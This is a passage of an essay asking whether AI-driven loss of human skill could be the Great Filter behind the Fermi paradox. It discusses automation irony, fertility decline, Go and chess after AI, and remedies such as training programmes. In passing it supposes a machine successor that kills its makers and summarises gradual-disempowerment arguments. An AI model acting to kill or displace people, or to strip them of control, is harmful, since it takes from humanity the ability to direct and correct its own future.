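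Losing many skills at once would be worse than losing the same skills one at a time, because people use related skills to recover a lost one. To make Fogbank again, engineers relied on other experts for a factory, pure chemicals, measuring instruments and electricity. If those experts' skills had also been lost, someone would have had to recover them first.

Written records would help most in fields where little of the knowledge is tacit. They would also have to survive and be readable without working computers. Experts could teach what the records leave out. If all training stopped today, the youngest experts might still be able to teach in fifty years. After that, their successors would have to experiment, as the Fogbank engineers did.

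Even if every record and every expert disappeared, it's hard to see why the loss would be permanent. People went from the first farms to nuclear weapons in roughly 10,000 years, with nobody to show them how. Hanson allows half a billion years for advanced life on Earth, which is enough for 50,000 attempts of that length. A second attempt might be harder because miners have already taken the most accessible coal, oil and ores, though the ruins of the first civilisation would contain plenty of refined metal. Henrich's mechanism could keep skills low only while populations stayed small and isolated, and human populations have grown before.

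AI teachers could make recovery much faster. An AI that had watched thousands of surgeons might pass on some of what they never wrote down, and it could correct a beginner's practice long after the last human surgeon had died. But people would have little reason to learn while the same machines were doing the surgery, and a breakdown that made people need the skill again might also leave them without the teacher.

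This problem is less serious if machines fail in one place or one field at a time. A hospital whose surgical robots stopped working could train people using AI that still worked elsewhere, and the failure would be a warning to other hospitals. A sudden failure everywhere would be far more dangerous, but it would remove the reason people had stopped learning. The loss would be most likely to last if the machines never failed badly enough for anyone to need the old skills again.

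## If machines keep the skills, has civilisation been stopped?

Machines that never failed badly would keep the power on, replace their own worn parts and open new mines when the old ones ran out. They could probably learn to do the same on an asteroid. The civilisation could then spread to the stars even if its people had forgotten everything their ancestors knew, and so could a machine successor that had killed its makers. In that case, the loss of skill would not explain why we see no sign of other civilisations.

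If instead the machines are not that good, some work is left that only people can do. Employers have to pay for it, so people have a reason to learn it. The mathematician Po-Shen Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, expects so much of this work, in every industry, that there won't be enough people to do it.

Anyone who thinks the loss of human skill is the Great Filter faces a dilemma. If machines can do everything people can, the civilisation can expand without skilled people. If they can't, people have a reason to keep learning skills.

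AI could also fall between these two cases if it is good enough to end the training of beginners but not good enough to maintain itself. Suppose an electricity company uses AI to check its cables and fix ordinary faults, so it has no work for trainees. It still needs senior engineers for faults nobody has seen before, but every senior engineer began as a trainee, so new people have no way to acquire the skill. The company could train someone at a loss, but a rival might then hire them.

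### The Mending Apparatus

E. M. Forster imagined how a society in this gap might end in *The Machine Stops* (1909). People live alone in underground rooms, where the Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. Specialists each know their own part, but nobody understands the whole. When the music develops a fault and the bathwater begins to smell, people complain at first, then get used to it. Then the beds stop appearing. In the part of the story reprinted in HiLobrow's *The Machine Stops (9)* (2015), Forster dates "the collapse of humanity" from this failure, and a committee calms the public by admitting that the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, needs repair itself.

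Forster's Machine stops working, but some people it had expelled are still living on the surface and may start again, so by Hanson's standard even this collapse might only be a delay.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge explained how real machines could leave people in a similar position. The paper is mainly about industrial plants where a computer controls the process and an operator watches for faults. An experienced operator can change the plant's output in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings back and forth. An experienced operator who has only watched for several years may have become a beginner again. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than usual. They also have less information. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their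 shift to get a feel for what it was doing, and an emergency leaves no time for that.

Watching an automatic system is difficult too, because even highly motivated people can't pay proper attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. An automatic controller can also make a growing fault hard to notice by compensating for it until it is too large to control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

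Former manual operators supervised the automated plants of 1983, which were "riding on their skills", and Bainbridge worried that later operators would lack those skills. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), unskilled supervisors would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over. The Brookings essay on borrowed expertise makes much the same argument about AI.

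Most people who ran those plants by hand in 1983 have since retired, and industry has not collapsed. Flying, which Bainbridge also used as an example, has become much safer, partly because airlines make pilots practise in simulators, as Bainbridge recommended. Bainbridge also suggested letting operators run a plant by hand for a short period in each shift. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, operators chose to switch the process to manual at night unless a manager was there.

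Training cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the greatest investment in training. An owner will find that expense easy to cut after the machines have worked for twenty years.

A calculation shows how the rarity of failures affects skill. Suppose that failures only an expert can fix happen at random, on average once every R years at each power station. An engineer who spends a thirty-year career at one station has a 1 − e^(−30/R) chance of seeing at least one.

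| Average time between failures at one station (years) | Chance of seeing one in a career | Failures a year across 1,000 stations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | almost 100% | 333 |
| 30 | 63% | 33 |
| 300 | 10% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 1% | 0.3 |

If a station fails once every 300 years, nine engineers in ten will retire without having dealt with a failure. But a team that travelled between a thousand stations would deal with about three a year, which might be enough to keep its members in practice and let them teach apprentices. A society could therefore preserve a rarely needed skill among a few specialists. An unfamiliar fault that struck every station at once, such as an error in shared software, would be much more dangerous.

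### Forty years in the gap

The gap also has to last long enough for the experts to disappear. Suppose that from now on nobody starts training in the profession described earlier, which has 100,000 experts, ten years of training and thirty-year careers.

| Years after the last trainee starts | Working experts | Experience of the newest expert (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0 |
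| 20 | 67,000 | 10 |
| 30 | 33,000 | 20 |
| 40 | 0 | – |

For about forty years, AI would have to be good enough to replace every trainee but not good enough to work without experts. Some retired experts could teach for another decade after that.

AI has recently improved much faster than this, at least at desk work. In the autumn of 2023, GPT-4 got about half of the Turkish pupils' maths problems right. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. AI went from school mathematics to the research frontier in about three years, less than a third of the time it takes to train one expert in the example.

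Machines may take much longer to learn to maintain themselves. Rousse and Scapini (2026) observe in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* that AI currently puts less direct pressure on the physical skills of craftspeople than on knowledge work done with computers. AI runs on chips, and making chips takes factories, pure chemicals, mines, and many people who can repair the equipment. Robots may need human help with this work for decades. As long as they do, beginners can still get paid to learn it, which keeps some people skilled.

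This protects the person who fixes the pump better than the person who works out what is wrong with it. If AI diagnoses every fault and a technician only follows its instructions, people will keep the manual skill and lose the judgement. If the AI then failed, they would be in trouble, although they would still have tools, spare parts and some idea of how a pump works.

AI might also stop improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose their influence over society, for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption in the meantime. If AI researchers are among the experts whom nobody replaces, progress could stall before machines can do the research themselves. The loss of skill would then keep the gap open. This is perhaps the most plausible way for the gap to last, but AI companies would soon notice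 the stall, and they have the money and motive to train more researchers.

A government could deliberately prolong the period in which people are still necessary but AI does much of the work that would make them capable. If it feared that machines would take over, it might forbid them to build or repair other machines but still let them do beginners' office work. However, a government that could enforce such a rule for forty years could also require companies to train people.

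Finally, employers might overestimate AI. A city could replace its bridge inspectors with AI that is worse at the job, and nobody might notice for years, because most bridges stay up regardless of who inspects them. Even mediocre AI could damage a profession this way if it was cheap and sounded confident. But in most fields, some of its many mistakes would soon become obvious. A whole profession would disappear only if the mistakes went unnoticed until its last members were too old to teach.

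Any of these could happen in some industry or country. To cause a worldwide collapse, the gap would have to stay open in most essential trades at once, and the machines would have to fail before they closed it. Even then, the collapse would be a setback unless something also stopped the survivors from relearning the lost skills.

### Machines with no aims of their own

We might also see no sign of capable machines because they do only what they are asked to do. Dougan (2026) relies on this idea in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, which suggests that other civilisations died out because they stopped having enough children. A species at the top of its food chain needs few offspring, medicine keeps most of them alive, contraception lets parents choose how many to have, and prosperity gives them other things to do. On Earth, the average number of children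 per woman fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, close to the figure of about 2.1 needed to keep a population steady.

Dougan expects the fertility rate to settle at about 1.35 children per woman, which would make each generation roughly 64% as large as the last. The population would then fall to ten million in 2549, ten thousand in 3002 and one in 3607. Dougan adds that, well before extinction, a shrinking population may lose the "critical mass" of innovators and workers it needs to maintain complex technology. Population decline could therefore cause people to lose skills even if AI never took a trainee's job.

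The forecast depends on average fertility staying low for centuries, which is doubtful if some families keep having more children than others. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a group in which women have three children each, generation after generation. If women outside the group have 1.35, the group will outnumber the rest of humanity after about nine generations. Children often live differently from their parents, so this may not happen, but depopulation can be the filter only if almost no planet has a group that keeps growing this way.

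Dougan recognises that machines could carry on without their makers, and asks why we don't see them colonising the galaxy. Dougan answers that machines never become conscious and remain tools, so they stop working when the last person dies because nobody needs them any more.

Dougan bases this conclusion largely on the silence, reasoning that if machines could become conscious, we would see them spreading through space. But the sky would look just as empty if nobody else had ever built a machine. Machines also don't seem to need consciousness to spread. Coconut palms colonise islands without, as far as anyone knows, being aware of it, and a self-copying probe would only have to follow instructions to mine, build and launch.

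Today's AI agents already work for long periods without instructions at every step. KunYuan, who founded an AI company in Singapore, describes agents in 2026 that use software tools, carry out long tasks and collaborate with other AI systems. Such an agent could continue its task if its owner died, but it could not keep its computer running for long. If everyone died tonight, power stations would shut down as they ran out of fuel or broke, and the AI systems would stop too. Dougan is therefore probably right about present machines, but the reason is that they can't maintain themselves. On Dougan's own forecast, people have nearly a thousand years to change that before the population falls to ten thousand.

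Obedient machines could also keep people alive and on their home planet. Suppose Habershaw's Eloi have servants that can repair themselves and build anything, but otherwise act only on request. The Eloi ask only for food and entertainment, so no ships leave. Their planet could stay silent for as long as the machines last.

But the Eloi's loss of skill would not stop them from expanding into space as long as their machines kept the skills and obeyed. Someone who couldn't add could ask the machines to settle the nearest star, and they would be able to do it. A group that wants to leave Earth today needs thousands of engineers, while the Eloi would need only one person with the unusual wish to go. The planet would stay silent only if nobody ever asked, or if something stopped the machines from carrying out the request. The filter would then be contentment, or a rule like those of Hanson's entrenched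 world government.

### A loss that no telescope could detect

Many people who worry about the loss of human skill would not be reassured if machines filled the galaxy. *AI Is an Existential Threat*, a 2023 essay in Scientific American, describes a philosophical danger rather than an apocalyptic one, in which humanity survives but people gradually lose the ability to make judgements for themselves, and their lives are poorer for it.

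Suppose two galaxies are full of engineered stars. In one, people understand and direct the engineering. In the other, machines do everything, and the remaining people don't know how their lights work. A distant astronomer might be unable to tell the galaxies apart. Most of us would probably prefer the first, but this is a judgement about which future is worth having, and we couldn't confirm it by finding out whether other civilisations exist. The Great Silence isn't evidence that we are heading for the second future, because a civilisation that filled a galaxy with engineered stars would be detectable. The loss of human understanding would also be just as bad if the whole of the Great Filter lay in the origin of life.

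Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their future without a war or a hostile AI. Governments and companies have had to take some account of people's wishes because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, those institutions have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this loss of control could result from present trends and incentives, without any single transformative advance in AI, and could amount to an existential catastrophe.

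People can lose influence without losing skill. In a country run by machines, they could still be excellent at chess but have no say in decisions. People can also hold power without having many practical skills. But the two losses are connected, because people who can't understand a decision will find it hard to object to it. KunYuan fears that they may still sign and approve everything after AI has chosen the evidence, ranked the options and written the reasons.

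Mathematicians have had to consider what they would lose if machines did their work. Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A famous problem used to be valuable partly because solving it took new ideas. Mathematicians then discussed and simplified these ideas for years, until students could learn them from a textbook. They also often gave students problems to develop their skills. The signatories fear that if AI mass-produces answers and nobody does this slower work, mathematicians will lose the "human transmission chain" between them. They expect other intellectual professions to face the same difficulty. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which mathematicians issued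 earlier in 2026, warns that AI often does most harm to students and people early in their careers.

Some of the reasons for people to keep understanding mathematics are practical. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they may get a correct answer to the wrong question. Cohn also argues that nobody can gain deep understanding passively, however good the teacher, and that current AI is much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. If this remains true, a society that relied on AI for answers would still need people who understood mathematics.

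In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Levent Doğan questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but remain fundamentally limited elsewhere. AI may also learn to choose good questions and explain its answers. That would weaken Cohn's practical argument, but leave the claim that it is good for people to understand things, whether or not anybody needs them to.

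Not every mathematician accepts that claim as the declaration states it. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who wrote the other response, calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Nguyen points out that finding longitude at sea was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody regrets that satellites now do it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees that mathematics is in crisis and that people learn from attempting problems. At about eleven, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, but discovered a pattern in sequences of numbers that made later lessons much easier. But Gowers denies that understanding is every mathematician's main goal, since some, including Gowers, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so.

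Nguyen's comparison works best for skills that are only a means to something else. A sailor wanted to know where the ship was, and a satellite provides that. But if someone wants to understand why a theorem is true, a machine can't do the understanding for them. The dilemma about machines therefore doesn't resolve the concern of people who value human understanding for its own sake, because better machines could keep civilisation going without preserving that understanding.

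Still, nobody could learn every skill people have ever had, so someone has to decide which to keep. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes keeping those that make individuals or communities autonomous. These skills are the general ability to make informed decisions over a lifetime, the skills of democratic decision-making, and abilities that AI can't simulate (its example is moral thinking). On this view, people can safely leave vacuuming to a robot and sums to a calculator, but should not let a language model choose whom they date or write their first academic essay.

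The paper's four arguments mix value with practical need. Two are based on autonomy and the right to an open future, and a third on the danger of unhealthy dependence. The fourth concerns a hypothetical electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics over a wide area. After such a pulse, people would need good judgement and fair ways of making decisions, but they would also need somebody who could restart the pumps that supply clean water. Electrical engineering is not obviously one of the paper's fundamental skills, so a society could keep all of those skills and still be unable to restore power.

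## Would nearly every civilisation lose its skills in this way?

A country where nobody remembered how to restart the water pumps would be in serious trouble, but such a loss of skill would help explain the Great Silence only if it happened to nearly every civilisation with AI. Planets differ, and the species on them presumably do too, so the cause would have to be something they all share.

### Cheaper than children

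Nearly every civilisation might lose its skills in this way because learning takes so long. Russell estimates that a person spends about ten years learning to be competent, and every generation has to start again. Copying a trained AI takes minutes. Any species whose young have to learn what their parents knew would eventually notice this difference.

Those who gave up AI would then fall behind their competitors. Suppose two countries are equally rich, and one of them gives up AI and grows one percentage point more slowly each year as a result. After a century it is a little over a third as rich as the other, and after three centuries about a twentieth. It might lose the ability to defend itself long before then.

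A civilisation could lose its skills even if nobody acted foolishly. A hospital that lets AI read its scans may catch more tumours. A mother gives her daughter sensible advice when she tells her not to spend ten years learning a job that a machine does for almost nothing.

But a country can use AI and still train people, which is much cheaper than giving AI up. Suppose a country of 50 million keeps 2,000 learners in each of 250 vital trades, slightly more than Henrich's formula requires for the hard skill in the earlier table. Even if these half a million people, one in a hundred, produced nothing, the country would be only a few per cent poorer than its rival, and it would not fall further behind each year. Many countries already spend that much on armed forces they hope never to use. No single firm would pay for this training, so a government or some other group would have to.

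### The Great Temptation

An older proposal is based on pleasure instead of cost. In *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2006) suggests that aliens get addicted to computer games rather than blowing themselves up. (This is not the Miller who compared the Great Filter with hostile AI.) Evolved minds pursue signs of reproductive success, such as tasty food and attractive mates, rather than pursuing it directly, and technology can supply the signs without the success. For example, watching friends on television takes less effort than having them, and pretending to colonise the galaxy in a film is far easier than doing it. Miller calls this the Great Temptation, and expects most intelligent species to die out gradually as they give more time to their pleasures and less to their children.

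Unlike most proposed filters, this one comes with a reason to expect the same trouble on every planet, since any evolved mind would probably rely on such signs. The evidence from Earth is weaker. Miller notes that the companies with the most patents in 2005 included IBM, Intel and Sony, but not Boeing. However, chips from IBM and Intel also run factories and rockets. Miller also complains that MIT graduates would rather design games than work for NASA, but those graduates are still good engineers and could change jobs. AI would make the temptation stronger by removing the need to earn a living, which Miller's game-players still had.

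Miller also describes an exception that would prevent the temptation from being a Great Filter. Personality varies and is partly inherited, so some families will resist. Miller thinks that Christian and Muslim fundamentalists and anti-consumerism activists already do, and that these "practical-minded breeders will inherit the earth", as similar aliens may have inherited a few other planets. If so, the temptation only delays a civilisation until the people who resist it are the majority.

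Karl Schroeder's novel *Permanence* (2002) has a filter that is closer to a loss of skill. Ćirković, in *Permanence – An Adaptationist Solution to Fermi's Paradox?*, treats it as a scientific hypothesis. Natural selection preserves intelligence only while it is useful. In the novel, species master their technology so well that they can maintain it without thinking. Over a very long time they lose the ability to think, and their descendants need no tools at all. A loss like this would be much harder to reverse than anything described so far, because the descendants would no longer have the brains to learn engineering, as people who were never taught it still do.

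But Schroeder's species settle many planets before they fade, so their decline would not explain why we see no sign of anyone. Ćirković adds that a civilisation could protect itself with "concentric rings" of safeguards, each of which starts working when the previous ones fail. In a later paper, *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), Ćirković also objects to the assumption that adaptation explains everything at all times.

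### One group is enough

Hanson expects selection to work against filters of this kind. Even if some event left a population with little urge to expand, the urge should return as long as people can still differ from one another. Nobody has to intend this. Crabgrass spreads without a purpose, and the plants that spread most are the ones we see. Hanson thinks stopping the process would take a strong world government that controlled births, local economic growth and even the spread of ideas.

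A country that keeps training engineers can repair machines that its neighbours can't, and it can send teachers or settlers to places where the machines have failed. Suppose a planet has 200 countries and each has a 1% chance of keeping up its training. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them stop is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so most planets would still have at least one country that trains capable people. If each country had a 5% chance, only about one planet in 28,000 would have none. Real countries copy each other and buy the same machines, so they are more likely to fail together than this suggests. For this to act as a filter, though, they would have to fail together on almost every planet.

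In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, Aaronson objects to all explanations in which aliens destroy themselves, hide or play video games. He argues that a million civilisations might differ from one another more than kangaroos differ from squid, and that we would notice if just one of them spread across a billion light years.

In *The Ones Who Look Outward*, the electrical engineer Brownlie (2026) proposes a filter in which civilisations fail to pass on knowledge, though AI is not the cause. Babylonian, Greek, Chinese and Islamic astronomers all studied the sky, but such traditions can end when institutions collapse or rulers lose interest. Brownlie suggests that perhaps very few civilisations keep science going long enough to reach the stars. Brownlie accepts that a single exception would refute any filter that depends on every species making the same choice, but replies that no civilisation,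 including ours, is known to have kept science going that long yet. We may also be early, because stars needed billions of years to produce the metals that technology requires.

Neither reply helps much. The filter was supposed to explain why nobody is known to have passed. If we are early, we don't need a filter to explain the silence. Ćirković also cites an estimate by Lineweaver and colleagues that Earth-like planets in our galaxy are 6.4 billion years old on average, nearly two billion years older than Earth. Brownlie's examples are also partly a history of recovery, since astronomical knowledge passed between these cultures through translation, trade and conquest, so another could continue when one stopped.

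### Who would keep training people?

Religious communities are Miller's example of people who abstain. Such a community grows without converts if each parent has, on average, more than one child who stays. With six children per couple, it can lose almost two thirds of them and still grow. The Amish, Christians who restrict their use of modern technology, have grown from about 5,000 people in 1900 to around 400,000 today. But Amish children usually leave school at about fourteen, and they learn to farm and build barns rather than run a chip factory. If everyone else disappeared, their descendants would have to rediscover most of engineering, which might take thousands of years but would only be a setback.

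Religion can also preserve a demanding craft. Carpenters have rebuilt the Shinto shrine at Ise in Japan about every twenty years since the seventh century, apart from a gap of more than a century during a period of civil wars. A carpenter who helps with one rebuilding when young can direct a later one. A power company could keep its staff's skills alive in a similar way by shutting down part of its grid and restarting it by hand every few years, but its customers would have to put up with the power cuts.

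Armed forces have a better reason to practise without machines, because their enemies will try to break the machines. The US Naval Academy had stopped teaching its students to navigate by the stars, but brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. But armies also have reason to rely heavily on AI, since a slow decision can lose a battle, and they depend on civilian factories for almost everything they use. States can also lose skills that matter to their security. The United States lost its ability to make Fogbank and plutonium pits, despite having strong reasons to preserve it. Some governments now order submarines at steady intervals, partly to keep designers and welders in practice.

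Rivals run by AI might conquer these groups or buy their land. But rivals strong enough to do this everywhere would probably be strong enough to expand into space, and we would expect to see the results. The competition that puts people who abstain from AI at a disadvantage also favours whoever expands. So for the loss of skill to be the filter, states run by AI would have to eliminate every group of skilled people and then become unable to maintain themselves. This could happen if their machines worked well for a century and then developed a fault that nobody understood. The same sequence would have to occur on nearly every planet, with no skilled group surviving even on an island or in orbit.

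### Why people still play chess

People sometimes keep learning things that machines do better. Chess is more popular than ever, nearly thirty years after Deep Blue's victory. Averre (2026), in *Chess is booming*, reports that Chess.com had 35 million registered accounts in June 2020 and now has more than 277 million members. Averre attributes the growth to the pandemic, smartphones and the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit*.

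Most of these members are not becoming experts. They played almost 2.8 billion games in the third quarter of 2026, or fewer than two a week each, even counting each game for both players. The former world champion Viswanathan Anand told Averre that many new fans have never been to a chess club and hardly any buy books. Still, a tiny fraction of 277 million people is enough to supply the next generation of grandmasters.

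The board game Go provides better evidence about skill. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It scored each move using KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. If KataGo's preferred move gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's gave 52%, the player's move scored 97 out of 100. The quality of play barely changed for 66 years. It rose sharply after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and players got strong programs of their own in 2017.

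The professionals did more than memorise the machines' moves. About 60% of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though by move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. The study covers only professionals and the first 60 moves of each game, and it has no comparison group. But it's hard to think of another cause for such a sudden change, which suggests that experts can learn from a machine that is better than they are.

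Go players also began to play more alike. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied the standard patterns that players use to open the game in each corner of the board. The four most popular patterns had made up 8 to 13% of the total for fifteen years. After strong programs became available, their share rose to as much as 37%. Shin and colleagues found that players were leaving familiar sequences earlier, but both findings can be true because players can combine the same few corner patterns in new ways across the whole board. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals who now practise every day by replicating AI's moves instead of developing their own style.

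This matters for Hanson's argument, which relies on groups being different. If engineers in every country learned from the same few AI models, they might all have the same blind spots, and the group expected to be the exception might fail too. Choi and colleagues also found that the best players adopted the new patterns more than weaker professionals did. They suggest this is because the programs don't explain their moves, so a player needs a lot of expertise to learn from them. Language models can explain their answers, but a society that had already lost its experts might still find it harder to learn from them.

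Go has survived. Lee (2024) writes in *8 years later*, a post on Google's blog, that the game became even more popular in Korea after the match. Google owns DeepMind, so the post is not a neutral source. But Lee himself retired in 2019, partly because even the best human player could no longer beat the machines.

### Sewage pumps and steam engines

Games are a poor guide to whether vital but dull skills would survive. Chess tournaments ban computers, so players still need to be good at chess, but a power company has no reason to ban computers. Beginners can also learn chess by playing each other for free, while nobody will let them practise on a live substation. Chess fans want to know who the best human player is, and few people have that interest in sewage maintenance.

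Even so, enthusiasts preserve some surprising things. Volunteers at Crossness, in London, have restored one of the Victorian steam engines that pumped the city's sewage. In 2008, a British charity finished *Tornado*, a new main-line steam locomotive, nearly fifty years after the railways stopped building them. The charity had to order the boiler from a works in Germany, where people still had the skill to make it.

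If one person in 10,000 learned a vital trade because they enjoyed it, Earth would have about 800,000 such people, or an average of 3,200 for each of 250 trades. But they would not be spread evenly. There would probably be plenty of locomotive builders and very few people who could test the switches that protect a power grid, so someone would still have to pay people to learn the less attractive trades.

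### Species unlike us

Much of what makes human skill fragile might not be true of other species. Our experts work for only a few decades. If another species' experts worked for 3,000 years, it would lose its skills only if AI remained good enough to replace trainees but not good enough to work without experts for all that time. AI would probably get past that stage, or the species would notice the problem, while nearly all of its experts were still working.

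Most people learn a trade because it pays, but another species might have other reasons to learn. If it chose mates for their skill at engineering, it might keep studying engineering no matter what machines could do. Many songbirds already learn songs from adults and use them to attract mates. Humans also take a long time to train because their childhoods are long, whereas another species might mature quickly or be born with much of its knowledge. Ćirković describes a suggestion by the palaeontologist David Raup that animals on other planets might evolve the ability to communicate by radio. Such animals could pass the ability on without teaching it.

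Other species could be more vulnerable than we are. If parents always died before their young were old enough to learn, as happens with many octopuses, a civilisation might depend on records and machines from the start. But a filter would have to stop the long-lived species and the singing engineers too. Learning might take all these species a lot of time and effort, but that alone doesn't mean every one of them would give it up.

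### Remedies that everyone would try

Suppose that nearly every civilisation does lose its skills and never recovers. Hanson (1998) hoped that knowing about a future filter might help us improve our chances. Carl Shulman is less hopeful. His *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012) illustrates the problem with an old story in which a man meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had expected to find him all along. If almost all civilisations like ours fail, then their attempts to save themselves almost never worked. Our choosing a particular remedy is therefore strong evidence that it will fail, unless we have good reason to think that hardly any other civilisation would choose it.

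The surgeons' rule of 3/n shows how much this depends on how many civilisations try the remedy. Suppose a million civilisations reached our stage and none expanded. The table gives the upper limit on a remedy's chance of success for different numbers that tried it.

| Civilisations that tried the remedy | Upper limit on its chance of success |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.0006% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 3% |
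| 1 | none |

Subsidised apprenticeships and examinations without AI would be near the top of this table, because any civilisation that worried about losing its skills would think of them. Awareness of the Great Filter would be there too, since other species can also notice that they see no signs of other civilisations and wonder why.

Turchin and Yampolskiy, in *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, propose choosing at random. If about a hundred civilisations have failed, we could toss a coin for each of seven yes-or-no decisions about our future, such as whether to develop a particular technology. This gives 128 combinations. If one of them is safe, we have just under a 1% chance of picking it, but perhaps none is. They also recognise that if every civilisation gambled like this, the gambling itself could be what destroyed them.

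Shulman's argument applies only if nearly all civilisations fail. If the loss of skill is just a local danger, perhaps because life is so rare that nobody else has ever faced it, there is no long list of failed civilisations to count against the obvious remedies. We can judge those remedies by ordinary evidence, such as whether apprentices become experts, and countries can copy what works elsewhere.

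The two possibilities call for opposite policies, but they are not equally likely. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the loss of skill is the Great Filter. An obvious remedy, such as training more engineers, might have a 50% chance of working if the danger is local and almost none if it is the filter, which gives it about a 47% chance overall. A strange remedy, chosen mainly because few others would think of it, might have a 5% chance either way. These numbers are invented, but the obvious remedy is the better one to try first unless we are nearly certain that the filter is real.
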